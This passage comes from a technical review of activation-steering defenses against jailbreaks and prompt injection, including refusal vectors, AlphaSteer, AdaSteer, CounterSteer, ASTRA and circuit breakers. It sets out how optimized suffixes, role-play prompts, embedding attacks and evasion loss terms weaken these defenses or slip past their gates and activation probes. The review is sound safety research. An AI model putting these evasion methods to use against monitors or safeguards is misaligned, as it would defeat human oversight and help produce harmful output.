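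The attack was limited partly by having to use real tokens. When Akar replaced the suffix tokens with freely chosen vectors, the German rate on Gemma at strength 1 rose from 53.3% to 96.7%, but the real tokens nearest to those vectors produced no German.

### GCG through the steered model

Bosco and Srinivasan report the most direct test of whether an optimized prompt can overpower a fixed vector in an appendix. They first ran GCG on plain Mistral-7B, fitting a separate 20-token suffix to each of 100 harmful requests over 500 steps. Then they ran the same search with the refusal vector installed and always on. They computed gradients and ranked candidates using the steered model, so the search accounted for the vector, the layers and the steering strength. They also checked that installing the vector changed the loss, because otherwise they could have unknowingly run an attack on the unsteered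 model.

They tested the resulting suffixes on the plain model, on the model with its usual gate, and on the model with steering always on. They ran the experiment with three random seeds, for 300 attacks in total. The table gives success rates as judged by ShieldGemma, which they trust more here than Llama Guard because Llama Guard tends to count a forced "Sure, here is" as compliance even if a refusal follows.

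| Suffix optimized on | No defense | Gated steering | Always-on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 17.7% | 3.7% | not given |
| Steered model | 16.0% (one seed) | 15.3% | 2.3% |

With always-on steering, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, or on about 7 of the 300. The same suffixes succeeded 15.3% of the time against the gated version, close to the rate with no defense. Both versions used the same vector at the same strength, so the difference came from the gate.

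The gate in this test scored the prompt at each layer and steered only the layers where the score was high enough. The suffixes lowered those scores, so the gate steered fewer layers. Suppose the push of 4 in the one-dimensional example comes from eight layers that each add 0.5. With all eight layers active, a jailbroken prompt at 1 ends up at 5. If the gate steers only three of them, the push is 1.5 and the prompt ends up at 2.5, which is below the refusal threshold, so the model answers.

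Although the attack was adaptive only against the vector, it mostly failed against the vector and got past the gate, probably because the detector and the vector use activations from the same part of the model. A suffix that counteracts a push toward refusal would then also make the detector less likely to flag the prompt as harmful.

The suffixes optimized with the vector don't seem to have pulled the activations much further from refusal than ordinary GCG does. If they had, they should have worked better on the plain model, but their success rate there, measured with Llama Guard, was 42%, compared with 41% for suffixes optimized without the vector. Either there were few stronger suffixes to find or 500 steps weren't enough to find them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

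Always-on steering made Mistral refuse 69% of the harmless XSTest requests, so Bosco and Srinivasan treat it as a diagnostic rather than something to deploy. The 2.3% result comes from this always-on version, while the system they propose had 15.3%.

### Making the vector count for less

Always-on steering is more practical if the defender applies it only to text that should never have a certain effect. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses it against prompt injection. It subtracts a direction associated with "treat this as an instruction" from every token an AI agent reads from a tool, such as the text of a web page, but leaves the user's own request unchanged. Across five models, agents kept 93% to 100% of their normal performance on a standard set of harmless tasks.

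CounterSteer keeps the length of each activation constant. With d as the direction, scaled to length 1, and α as the strength, the edit is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − αd) / ‖h − αd‖

This turns the activation without changing its length, and a longer activation turns less. If h has length 10 and is perpendicular to d, a strength of 4 turns it by about 22 degrees. If h has length 12.5, the same edit turns it by only about 18 degrees, as much as a strength of 3.2 would turn the original activation. An attacker who could write text that produces longer activations would weaken the defense without having to oppose the vector.

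To work out how much longer activations would have to be to overpower the vector, Russinovich lowered the steering strength on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The test used injections that keep the agent's action but change one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Without any defense, 80.8% of them succeeded, compared with 9.6% at full steering strength. With the strength reduced to simulate activations 1.25 times as long, 59.6% succeeded, so that increase in length would remove most of the vector's protection against this kind of attack.

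Changing the text didn't bring the activations close to that length. Russinovich tried 14 ways to lengthen the injected instruction's activations, including filler tokens with unusually long activations, runs of digits or spaces, and odd capitalization. The best one made them 1.006 times as long. The filler's own activations reached 1.17 times the normal length, but this didn't carry over to the instruction. Adding hyphens or alternating capitals made the activations 4% to 9% shorter, which strengthened the defense. None of the attacks succeeded more often than the unmodified injections.

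This is good evidence that the obvious tricks fail on this model, but weaker evidence that an optimizer would fail, because the filler was chosen by screening 2,048 candidates and the other changes followed fixed patterns. Russinovich also did not test a related attack in which the injected text starts with a low component along the direction that the defense subtracts.

### Going around the direction

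Ordinary jailbreaks did much better than GCG against the fixed vector on Mistral. Gated and always-on steering gave the same results in this test, since the gate always fired. The rates come from Llama Guard, so they aren't comparable with ShieldGemma's 2.3%.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 96.0% | 15.0% |
| Fictional framing | 96.5% | 81.5% |
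| Persona role-play | 63.5% | 78.0% |

The role-play prompts were written without any knowledge of the vector, and steering made them more successful. Llama-3.1-8B was more resistant. Steering cut the success rate of fictional framing on that model from 19.5% to 1.0%, and role-play rarely worked on it even without steering.

The one-dimensional model can't easily explain why adding the refusal vector would help a jailbreak. Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments on Falcon-Mamba suggest that a persona acts partly through a direction of its own. Adding the refusal vector barely affected role-play attacks on that model, and removing the persona direction made them more successful, but doing both stopped them. The same combination raised attack success from 19% to 57% on RWKV-6 and from zero to 8.3% on Zamba2, so a defender can't assume that a second vector will stop these attacks.

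Increasing the steering strength doesn't reliably help either. On Mistral, prefix injection started succeeding more often again once the vector was too strong, and Zamba2 was even more sensitive. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered Zamba2's residual stream at 0.2 times the typical activation length, attack success fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. At 0.3 times, it rose to 88.3%, and nearly all the answers were coherent. A stronger push is always safer in the one-dimensional model, but the later layers of a real network can turn it into compliance.

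Russinovich found a similar gap only by rewording the injections. For each of 18 test cases, an automated search tried 24 phrasings of the injection and counted the case as broken if any of them worked. Injections that tried to make the agent call a different tool broke 3 cases, while those that only changed a detail of a legitimate action broke 13, compared with all 18 without the defense. Some of the most successful phrasings were bland corrections, whereas the vector was derived from injections that asserted authority.

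The vector may have little to remove in these attacks. A probe on the activations over the injected text could barely predict whether the model would obey (AUROC 0.527). The AUROC rose to 0.824 once the model was choosing the detail to write. CounterSteer intervenes only on the text that the agent reads, so it acts before the decision becomes detectable.

### How hard the attackers have tried

Other gradient attacks on fixed vectors have had limited success. Bosco and Srinivasan optimized suffixes through the gated defense on Falcon-Mamba. The suffixes succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the defense, and the detector fired on every prompt. Russinovich's GCG attack, which used the exact vector, compromised 2 of 52 cases. A fixed refusal vector protected less well in Sheng and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, where 200 steps of GCG through the steered model succeeded 20.5%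 of the time, compared with 42.5% on the plain model.

These attacks were narrow, though. Bosco and Srinivasan limited their search to 20 tokens. If a prompt's effect against a refusal vector builds with length, as the effect of added examples did against Bigelow and colleagues' persona vectors, a long prompt could succeed where a short suffix fails. None of these studies tested this on a fixed refusal vector.

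Bosco and Srinivasan's search also used a weak target, "Sure, here is", whereas the original GCG target goes on to restate the request. A steered model can produce those three words and then refuse, which meets the search's target but gives the attacker nothing useful. An attacker could use a longer target or optimize the refusal component directly, as Directional-GCG does. On Gemma, Akar's activation loss produced twice as many jailbreaks as an ordinary target response, but on Qwen it produced fewer.

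The search also ran from only one starting suffix for each request and seed. An attacker can restart from a different suffix and keep whatever works. If every attempt had an independent 2.3% chance, ten attempts would succeed 21% of the time. The true ten-attempt rate is probably lower, because some requests are harder than others and will keep failing, but the single-attempt rate still understates the risk.

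Bosco and Srinivasan generally scored only the first 64 tokens of each answer, which may also make the defense look stronger than it is. When they let steered Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, prefix injection's success rate rose from 5% to 17.5%, because the model sometimes began with a disclaimer and then complied. Only about a tenth of those longer answers were coherent, so it's hard to say how many were useful to an attacker.

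Most of the models were also small. Akar's had at most 4 billion parameters, and Mistral has 7 billion. A larger model might refuse more firmly, or it might give an attacker more ways to phrase a request, and the evidence here doesn't favor either possibility.

Nobody has shown that an optimized suffix can easily overpower a fixed vector, and direct searches for such a suffix mostly failed. But those searches were modest, and an attacker has little reason to use only this method. On Mistral, a role-play prompt that anyone could write got past the same vector most of the time.

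## Steering whose strength depends on the input

A fixed vector steers every prompt it is applied to with the same strength. This is too strong for harmless requests, and a gate meant to exempt them can misfire on unfamiliar prompts. Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, and all three scored 0% on two math benchmarks because the gate classified math problems as harmful.

Input-dependent steering replaces the gate with a formula that sets the steering strength high for harmful prompts and near zero for harmless ones. But an attacker may find it no harder to make the formula return a low strength than to keep a gate from firing.

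### AlphaSteer's null space

AlphaSteer's edit is h′ = h + λΔh, where the matrix Δ turns an activation into a push. Sheng and colleagues want benign activations to produce no push at all:

ΔH = 0

Each column of H is the activation at the last token of one benign prompt. The equation holds if every row of Δ is perpendicular to every benign activation. The vectors with this property make up the null space of H. AlphaSteer builds Δ from them in four steps:

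1. Record the activations of about 14,000 benign prompts and compute HHᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by how far the benign activations extend along each one.
3. Take the directions that benign activations barely use as the columns of U, and set P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P deletes the part of an activation that lies in the other directions, so Ph is close to zero for a benign h.
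4. Set Δ = MP, and fit M by linear regression so that MPh comes out close to the refusal vector r on 2,000 malicious prompts.

Whatever M turns out to be, a benign activation gives M(Ph) ≈ 0.

Real benign activations extend at least slightly in most directions, so AlphaSteer treats the 60% of directions in which they extend least as unused. On Llama-3.1-8B, the other 40% (about 1,638 of 4,096) form a benign subspace, and the part of an activation inside this subspace does not affect the push. The activations of harmless test prompts had 96% to 99% of their squared length in the subspace, which left little for Δ to act on.

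Suppose, in two dimensions, that all benign activations lie on the horizontal axis and a typical malicious activation is (3, 4). P keeps only the vertical coordinate, and the regression learns to add the full refusal vector r when that coordinate is 4. Steering then adds (y/4)·r to an activation (x, y).

| Activation | Push |
|---|---|
| Benign prompt at (5, 0) | none |
| Malicious prompt at (3, 4) | r |
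| The same request moved to (3, 2) | half of r |
| Moved to (3, 0) | none |
| Moved to (3, −4) | −r, away from refusal |

An attacker who rewrites the prompt so that its activation lands on (3, 0) faces the unsteered model. The formula depends on what the prompt asks for only through the vertical coordinate. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation edits, states that the push approaches r for malicious prompts whose activations resemble the malicious training data.

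The example doesn't show that such a prompt exists. The attacker has to find real tokens that remove the vertical part and still get a harmful answer.

### A probe without a threshold

The attacker's target is simpler than a 1,638-dimensional subspace. The regression in step 4 asks for the same output, r, on every malicious prompt. Its solution therefore always points along r, and the formula reduces to

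Δh = (w·h) r

Here w is a single vector, the linear probe one would get by training for an output of 1 on malicious prompts while ignoring the benign subspace. At each steered layer, AlphaSteer multiplies a fixed refusal vector by this probe's score.

AlphaSteer is therefore similar to a gate. A gated defense with a linear probe would compute the same kind of score and compare it with a threshold, while AlphaSteer uses the score to set the steering strength. An attacker can suppress the steering by bringing this score near zero at each steered layer, and the activation doesn't have to look benign in any other respect.

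Without a threshold, an attacker also benefits from partial progress. Lowering w·h by a third removes a third of AlphaSteer's push, whereas lowering a gate's score from 0.9 to 0.6 has no effect if the gate fires above 0.5. And because w·h can go negative, AlphaSteer could in principle push a prompt toward compliance, as in the last row of the table.

Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that even a partial reduction in the score could defeat the defense against some attacks. They tested AlphaSteer at several strengths on FlipAttack, a family of jailbreaks that flips the order of characters or words in the request. At λ = 0.5, the setting they use for Llama-3.1-8B, the defense stopped 99% of attacks from one variant. At 0.45 it stopped 49%, and at 0.4 only 2%. Since λ and w·h multiply each other, lowering the score by a fifth at every steered layer would have the same effect as lowering λ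 from 0.5 to 0.4. Other attacks would need a much larger reduction. AlphaSteer stopped 99% of prompts from AdvPrompter, which uses a language model to write suffixes, even at λ = 0.1.

The developer can shrink the benign subspace, but harmless prompts then lose their exemption from steering too. The table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused about half of the jailbreaks without the defense. The jailbreak column gives the average over seven published attacks.

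| Directions exempt from steering | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Math problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,686 | 82% | 93% | 81% |
| 2,867 | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| 1,638 (default) | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| 410 | 98% | 88% | 78% |
| 41 | 99% | 78% | 33% |

AlphaSteer works surprisingly well with 90% of directions exempt, so these jailbreaks evidently leave a strong signal in the remaining 10%, although none of them was designed to remove it.

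### AlphaSteer's adaptive test

In the test mentioned earlier, Sheng and colleagues ran a 200-step GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B against both a fixed vector and AlphaSteer. The attack had full access to the steering method. The table compares the results with those for the GCG prompts in their main benchmark.

| System | GCG prompts stopped, main benchmark | Stopped, adaptive test | Final loss, adaptive test |
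|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58% | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% | 1.78 |

The attack was strong enough to lower the fixed vector's defense success rate by about 20 points, but it lowered AlphaSteer's by only 1.5. This is real evidence in AlphaSteer's favor, and few papers on steering defenses include any adaptive test.

The search ran for only 200 steps, though, compared with 500 in the original GCG experiments. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual for GCG, a final loss of 1.28 means that even the undefended model gave each target token a typical probability of only 28%, and with AlphaSteer the figure was 17%. The target response was still far from likely on all three systems when the search ended, so the test shows that AlphaSteer slows GCG down but doesn't show how far a longer attack would get.

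It's also odd that AlphaSteer did better than the fixed vector. On a typical malicious prompt, the two defenses add roughly the same vector, apart from the strength setting. With AlphaSteer, the attacker can also lower the score, which should make an attack with a good optimizer more effective.

Sheng and colleagues attribute the result to a "more complex geometry" that GCG has to overcome. This explanation is not very convincing, because the push at each layer always points along the same vector. Gibberish suffixes may instead look so unlike benign text that they raise w·h, which would make the push larger than r. The two systems may also have used different strengths. Or the search may have failed, since a high loss can be a sign of misleading gradients. Tracking w·h over the 200 steps would help separate these explanations.

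The attack also didn't target the benign subspace. Its gradients passed through Δ, so the search could have lowered the score if that made the target response more likely, but Sheng and colleagues describe no loss term that directly rewards a small push. Such a term would be easy to add, for example by summing the size of w·h over the steered layers, and similar evasion terms defeated HiddenDetect and SaP.

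### What AlphaSteer misses alone

Subhadip Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* combines AlphaSteer with the response probe described earlier, which halts suspicious answers. AlphaSteer is meant to handle harmful prompts, and the probe is meant to handle prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

Mitra originally reported that AlphaSteer failed against half of the prefilling attacks and that the combination stopped nearly all of them. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including the finding that AlphaSteer is weak against prefilling. The note also covers the response probe, so the figures given earlier for attacks on that probe are no longer evidence.

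The remaining argument is theoretical. A defense that decides whether to intervene by comparing an activation with a benign reference at a single layer can't catch an attack whose activation matches that reference. The two-dimensional example illustrates this point, which is true almost by definition but doesn't establish that prefilling, or any other practical attack, produces such an activation. Adding a second check on the answer is still sensible, since an attacker would have to keep the activations looking harmless for longer, but nobody has yet shown how much it adds to AlphaSteer.

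### AdaSteer's two laws

AlphaSteer steers more strongly when a prompt looks more malicious. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a steering strength that also depends on how far the prompt is from being refused. It measures each activation's position along two directions, both starting from the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answered.

The rejection direction points from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful prompts that it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lying further back along this direction needed a stronger push before the model refused them, and that the relationship was nearly linear. They call this the rejection law and fit a line to it:

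λᵣ = wᵣ · (position along the rejection direction) + bᵣ

The slope wᵣ is negative, so a prompt further from refusal gets a larger push.

The harmfulness direction, despite its name, points from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmless prompts that it answered. By the harmfulness law, prompts further along it need more help to avoid a false refusal. A second line sets the strength of a compliance push:

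λ_c = w_c · (position along the harmfulness direction) + b_c

To fit the lines, the researchers steered harmful prompts at various strengths until the model refused, and steered harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused until it answered. They then adjusted the fit on a small development set that included jailbreaks.

The rejection law works well against an attacker who tries to overpower the vector. In the one-dimensional model, where the language model refuses above 3, a fixed push of 4 moves a prompt at −2 only to 2, so the attack succeeds. If the push were instead 4 minus the prompt's position, a prompt at 1 would get a push of 3 and a prompt at −2 would get a push of 6. Both would end up at 4, so moving a prompt further from refusal would no longer help the attacker.

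But a harmless request at 0 would also end up at 4, and the model would refuse it. Only the compliance push prevents this, so the defense depends on telling harmful and harmless prompts apart along the second direction. The formula for the compliance vector projects it onto the rejection direction, so the two pushes act along the same line and can cancel. If an attacker made a harmful prompt score as harmless, AdaSteer would therefore give it a compliance push that offsets the refusal push.

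Across seven existing attacks, AdaSteer raised the share resisted from 41% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 86% on Gemma-2-9B. The attacks include encoded requests and role-play, but none targets the harmfulness score. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking AdaSteer with a steering attack, which requires access to the model's activations.

### Training the push against simulated jailbreaks

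AlphaSteer and AdaSteer both learn from a fixed set of prompts, so an attacker can look for activations that the set doesn't cover. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) tries to fill those gaps during training by generating simulated jailbreaks in the model's activation space, without needing any real ones.

A third-party summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* describes the method. A small neural network f assigns every activation a height, with refusal activations higher than the rest. When a prompt arrives, the defense moves its activation uphill in several small steps:

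h ← h + η∇f(h)

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient of f at h and η is the step size. Training flattens f around benign activations, so steering hardly moves them, and steepens it around jailbroken ones. Both the size and the direction of the steering can vary with the activation, which AlphaSteer's single score doesn't allow.

Training alternates between attack and defense. The attack step starts from the activations of refused requests and searches for directions that would change the model's behavior and that the current landscape handles badly. The defense step then reshapes the landscape to push those activations back toward refusal. The attacks exist only as vectors, and each is a straight-line shift from a refused request. The summary notes that ciphers and other encoded requests might produce activations that such shifts don't reach.

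The abstract of *Steering Beyond the Support* reports attack success mostly below 5% across three models and six classical jailbreak families, which the summary lists as GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP and few-shot prompting. These are known attack methods, so this result does not cover attacks designed around the defense.

According to the summary, the paper also includes two adaptive tests on Mistral-7B. They use StrongREJECT, an automated score for how harmful and useful an answer is.

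| Attack on Mistral-7B | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| No defense | 63.3 |
| Defended, attack not adapted | 7.1 |
| GCG optimized through the defended model | 12.6 |
| GCG that also minimizes the slope of f | 15.5 |

The last attack directly rewards prompts that receive a small push, which AlphaSteer's test did not do. It did somewhat better than GCG run through the defense without that reward, and together the changes more than doubled the score. The defense still kept about 85% of its benefit over the undefended model. This is encouraging, but without the number of search steps, it is hard to know how much the result shows.

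The summary also reports that AlphaSteer did worse against jailbreak families missing from its training data. On Mistral-7B, its score (lower is better) was between 1.8 and 8.4 for families in the training data but above 30 for unseen ones. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer stopped over 90% of attacks on average, even though those attacks were also kept out of its training data. How well it handles a new attack may depend heavily on which other attacks it was trained on.

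### When the attacker can optimize an image

Text attacks have to swap whole tokens, which makes it hard to adjust a score precisely. Image attacks can do this more easily because they can follow the gradient directly, changing pixel values by tiny amounts. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) tested image attacks against ASTRA, their steering defense for vision-language models, which take an image along with text.

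ASTRA starts with 16 images that jailbreak the model. For each one, it hides random parts of the image, measures how the chance of a compliant answer changes, and identifies the 15 image tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak. The difference between the activation with and without those tokens, averaged over the images, gives a harmful direction v. While the model writes its answer, ASTRA subtracts v in proportion to how strongly each new activation points that way:

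h′ = h − α‖h‖ · max(cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · v, with v of length 1

Wang and colleagues computed the vector h₀ by averaging activations from answers about 21 ordinary images. Subtracting it, which they call calibration, matters because activations tend to cluster far from the origin, where they all point in roughly the same direction. For example, if h₀ is (10, 10) and v is (1, 0), the activations (11, 10) and (9, 10) have cosines of 0.74 and 0.67 with v. After subtracting h₀, the cosines are 1 and −1.

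The max makes ASTRA partly a gate. The push is zero when the calibrated activation has a negative projection onto v. Otherwise it varies smoothly, as in AlphaSteer.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the model's weights as well as v, h₀ and α, and used projected gradient descent (PGD) to optimize 30 images against the defended model. PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient while keeping each one within a set distance of its original value. Wang and colleagues ran it for 2,500 steps. The table gives the range of jailbreak success rates across four limits on pixel changes, from 16 levels out of 255 to no limit.

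| Model | No defense | ASTRA, attack not adapted | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 52–56% | 5–14% | 30–35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still gives robust protection in most cases, which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but not for jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL. ASTRA reduced the success rate of those jailbreaks by more than 50 percentage points when the attacker did not account for the defense, but by only 7 to 13 points when the attacker did. ASTRA was more effective in a separate test that used images designed to make Qwen2-VL write toxic text. The average toxicity score was 9% to 25% with ASTRA under the adaptive attack, compared with 50% to 56% without the defense.

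These success rates don't show whether the images weakened the steering or overpowered it. They also come from different models and a different formula than AlphaSteer's 95.5%, so the gap between the two tests isn't due only to using images instead of text. Still, ASTRA had looked very effective against attacks that weren't designed to counter it, and on Qwen2-VL a well-informed attacker with a better search removed most of that protection.

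## Embedding attacks as worst-case tests

The attackers in ASTRA's test could adjust an image by following the gradient, but an attacker who types text has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. Embedding attacks remove this restriction by letting the attacker directly set the embeddings, which are the input vectors the model normally looks up for each token. An evaluator can use these attacks to test whether a defense would still work if finding the right tokens were easy.

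### How much the attacker can change

Attacks differ in how freely they can change what the model processes. With real tokens, attackers choose from the vocabulary, which for Llama 3 means about 128,000 possible vectors at each position. With a soft prompt, they add vectors that can take any values. Adding 16 vectors to the input of Llama-3-8B gives them 16 × 4,096, or 65,536, numbers to adjust. They can also shift the embedding of every token already in the prompt, usually within a set distance of its original value. The freest attacks change activations inside the model instead of its input.

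*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) described embedding attacks on open models and judged them considerably more powerful than token attacks. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, then worked out the method in detail. They appended a block of vectors e to a harmful request and repeatedly updated it:

e ← e − η · sign(∇L)

Here L is a loss like GCG's and η is the step size. The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in the block moves by the same amount at each step. All the vectors change at once, whereas GCG swaps one token at a time. The researchers set no limit on how far the vectors could move.

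On four open models, attacks fitted to individual requests got a compliant-looking answer to at least 99.4% of requests at some point during the search. A universal attack, fitted to many requests at once, succeeded on close to 100% of requests it hadn't been fitted to. These figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success, because Schwinn and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They presented the attack mainly as a threat to open models, whose users can feed in any vectors they want.

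### What a failed attack shows

An attacker who can feed a model any vector can also feed it the embeddings of real tokens, so the best possible embedding attack is at least as good as the best possible token attack.

Suppose the input is a single number, the real tokens are at 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker's loss is lowest at 2.4. The loss is 0.1 there, 0.9 at 2, and higher at 1 and 3. The best token attack reaches a loss of 0.9, and the best embedding attack reaches 0.1. If the best embedding attack could not get the loss below 0.9, no token attack could either.

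But a real optimizer may not find 2.4. If its steps are too large, it could overshoot and stop at 5, where the loss is 2, and the token at 2 would then do better. So a failed embedding attack sets no limit on what token attacks can do, unless the evaluator can show that it came close to the best possible one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an attack shows only that the worst case is at least this bad. Showing that it is no worse requires a mathematical certificate, and certification methods have trouble with models this large.

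The guarantee also covers only the positions the attacker controls. Testing a soft prompt of 16 vectors after the request doesn't rule out an attack that places a long role-play before it. An attack that moves each embedding only slightly may be unable to turn one word into another, so it could miss a simple paraphrase. A successful embedding attack also doesn't show that any token prompt would succeed, because it can use embeddings that match no token, such as the one at 2.4 in the example.

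### Breaking circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful content, show how misleading a failed embedding attack can be. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested them with an embedding attack that optimized for an affirmative opening, and the attack mostly failed. This was surprising, because an attacker with unlimited freedom over the input would be expected to succeed.

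*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) repeated the test with three changes. Schwinn and Geisler used signed gradient descent because ordinary gradient descent was very sensitive to its step size. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, because models that started from the x's wrote the target opening and then went on producing x's. They also generated an answer after every five steps, up to 20 answers per request, and counted the attack as a success if any of these answers was harmful.

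| Embedding attack on the circuit-breaker models | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also checking 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The last row uses an easier standard for success than the first two, but it's fair because an attacker can read 20 answers and keep the best. The researchers did no tuning. They checked 20 of the outputs by hand and found that the judge had wrongly called one harmful, so judging errors can't explain much of the change.

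Bailey and colleagues broke the Llama model differently, by optimizing one universal block of embeddings that succeeded on 95% of held-out harmful requests. They attribute this success to optimizing for a long harmful answer, whereas the original attack had aimed for a short affirmative opening.

This explanation makes sense given how circuit breakers work. A model can write "Sure, here is" before the content becomes harmful enough to disrupt its activations, and then produce gibberish. If an attack optimizes only the opening, the gibberish doesn't affect its loss. With a long target, the gibberish raises the loss, so the search has to find an input that keeps the model coherent throughout. But a long target can't be necessary, because Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% without listing it among their changes. Neither team varied the target length alone, so it isn't clear how much each change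 contributed.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack later beat circuit breakers with ordinary text. In this case, the embedding attacks had correctly shown that the defense was weaker than it looked.

### Lower detector scores without trying

Bailey and colleagues also trained probes and outlier detectors on the circuit-breaker model's activations. On the ordinary Llama model, these detectors caught most embedding attacks optimized without an evasion loss. On the circuit-breaker model, several detectors missed attacks of this kind, often catching none.

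The researchers suggest that circuit breakers contain a kind of built-in detector. Training has to make the model disrupt its activations only on harmful content, so something in the weights must distinguish harmful content from harmless content. An attacker who wants a coherent harmful answer has to avoid triggering this mechanism. An input that does so by making the activations resemble those for harmless content may also evade a separate probe.

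Some detectors still worked. The outlier detector that reads the end of the prompt did better on the circuit-breaker model than on the ordinary one, probably because circuit-breaker training had made harmful activations more unusual. Probes that read the answer caught the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, though with lower scores than for plain harmful requests. When the attackers added an evasion loss, they got past these detectors too and still jailbroke the model more than 75% of the time.

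Latent adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed activations, gave similar results. An embedding attack aimed only at getting a harmful answer again lowered the scores of many detectors, and attacks explicitly designed to evade the detectors also worked.

These results matter for a developer who wants to add a steering gate to a model with circuit breakers. If two defenses each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 1%. But if an attack on the first defense also hides the prompt from the second, the pair could let through nearly 10%. A gate that checks the prompt is more vulnerable to this than a monitor that checks the answer.

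### Training the model to stay readable

Instead of retraining a detector whenever an attack gets past it, a developer can leave the detector alone and retrain the model. Bailey and colleagues call this obfuscated adversarial training. It has four steps:

1. Train a detector to separate harmful activations from benign ones, then freeze it.
2. Search for embedding suffixes that draw harmful answers and get past the detector.
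3. Update the model's weights so that the frozen detector classifies those inputs correctly.
4. Go back to step 2.

They applied it to Llama-3-8B with a logistic regression detector. Without the training, 256 steps of a universal embedding attack (about 10 minutes on one GPU) reached a 95% jailbreak rate with no detections. With the training, 16,384 steps (about 10 hours) reached a 35% jailbreak rate, still with no detections.

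The attacker needed 64 times as many steps and still got a much worse result. This is a real improvement, but 10 hours on one GPU is little compute, and an attacker needs to find a universal suffix only once. The researchers conclude that the training makes attacks harder but doesn't make the detector robust.

In 2026, a researcher studied how this defense fails on two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model had six frozen linear probes that monitored the answer as the model wrote it. The attacker could move the embedding of every token in the user's prompt within a fixed distance, and had between 32 and 256 optimization steps. The table shows how many answers the probes caught and how harmful the answers were on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale.

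| Attack steps | 1B: detected | 1B: harmfulness | 3B: detected | 3B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 0.68 | 61.7% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 35.0% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

Attacks that optimized only for the harmful answer scored between 0.80 and 0.85 for harmfulness, and the probes caught all of them. So these models didn't share the weakness of the circuit-breaker model, where attacks that broke the model also evaded the detectors. To evade the probes, the attacker had to target them directly, which at 256 steps reduced harmfulness only from about 0.85 to 0.81.

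The researcher also looked for the part of the added weights that raised the probes' scores. Removing this part from the 1B model lowered detection at 32 steps from 21.7% to about 10%. Stronger attacks didn't reverse its effect. In the 1B model, its output kept growing slightly, but the attack pushed the activations much further in the opposite direction. In the 3B model, the strongest attack suppressed about 65% of this part's normal output.

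This is a small case study. The zero detections at 256 steps come from 60 cases per model, but those are 20 prompts with three starting points each. Even if the prompts were independent, zero detections in 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. Each model size had one training run and no matched model without the training, so the results can't show what the training changed or whether larger models resist better.

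The harmfulness scores also need some caution because the models may have been reciting text that the attacker already had, which is less useful to an attacker than a new answer. The attacker optimized for a particular harmful answer, and at 256 steps the models gave that text a high probability. If the reported loss is an average per token, the typical probability of each token was about 88% in the 1B model and 93% in the 3B model.

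This problem affects embedding attacks generally, because a large block of freely chosen numbers can carry a lot of information about the target text. For this reason, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) use only universal attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A single suffix can't contain the answers to questions it wasn't fitted to, so a harmful answer to a new question has to come from the model.

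### Changing the activations directly

The Activation Steering Attack in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker even more freedom. The attacker adds a vector δ to the model's activation h at one layer while the model generates its answer. In the basic version, δ is random noise, rescaled so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of h.

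The researchers tried the attack separately at every intermediate layer on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for five chat models.

| Model | Harmful answers without noise | With noise, best single layer | With noise, success at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
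| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

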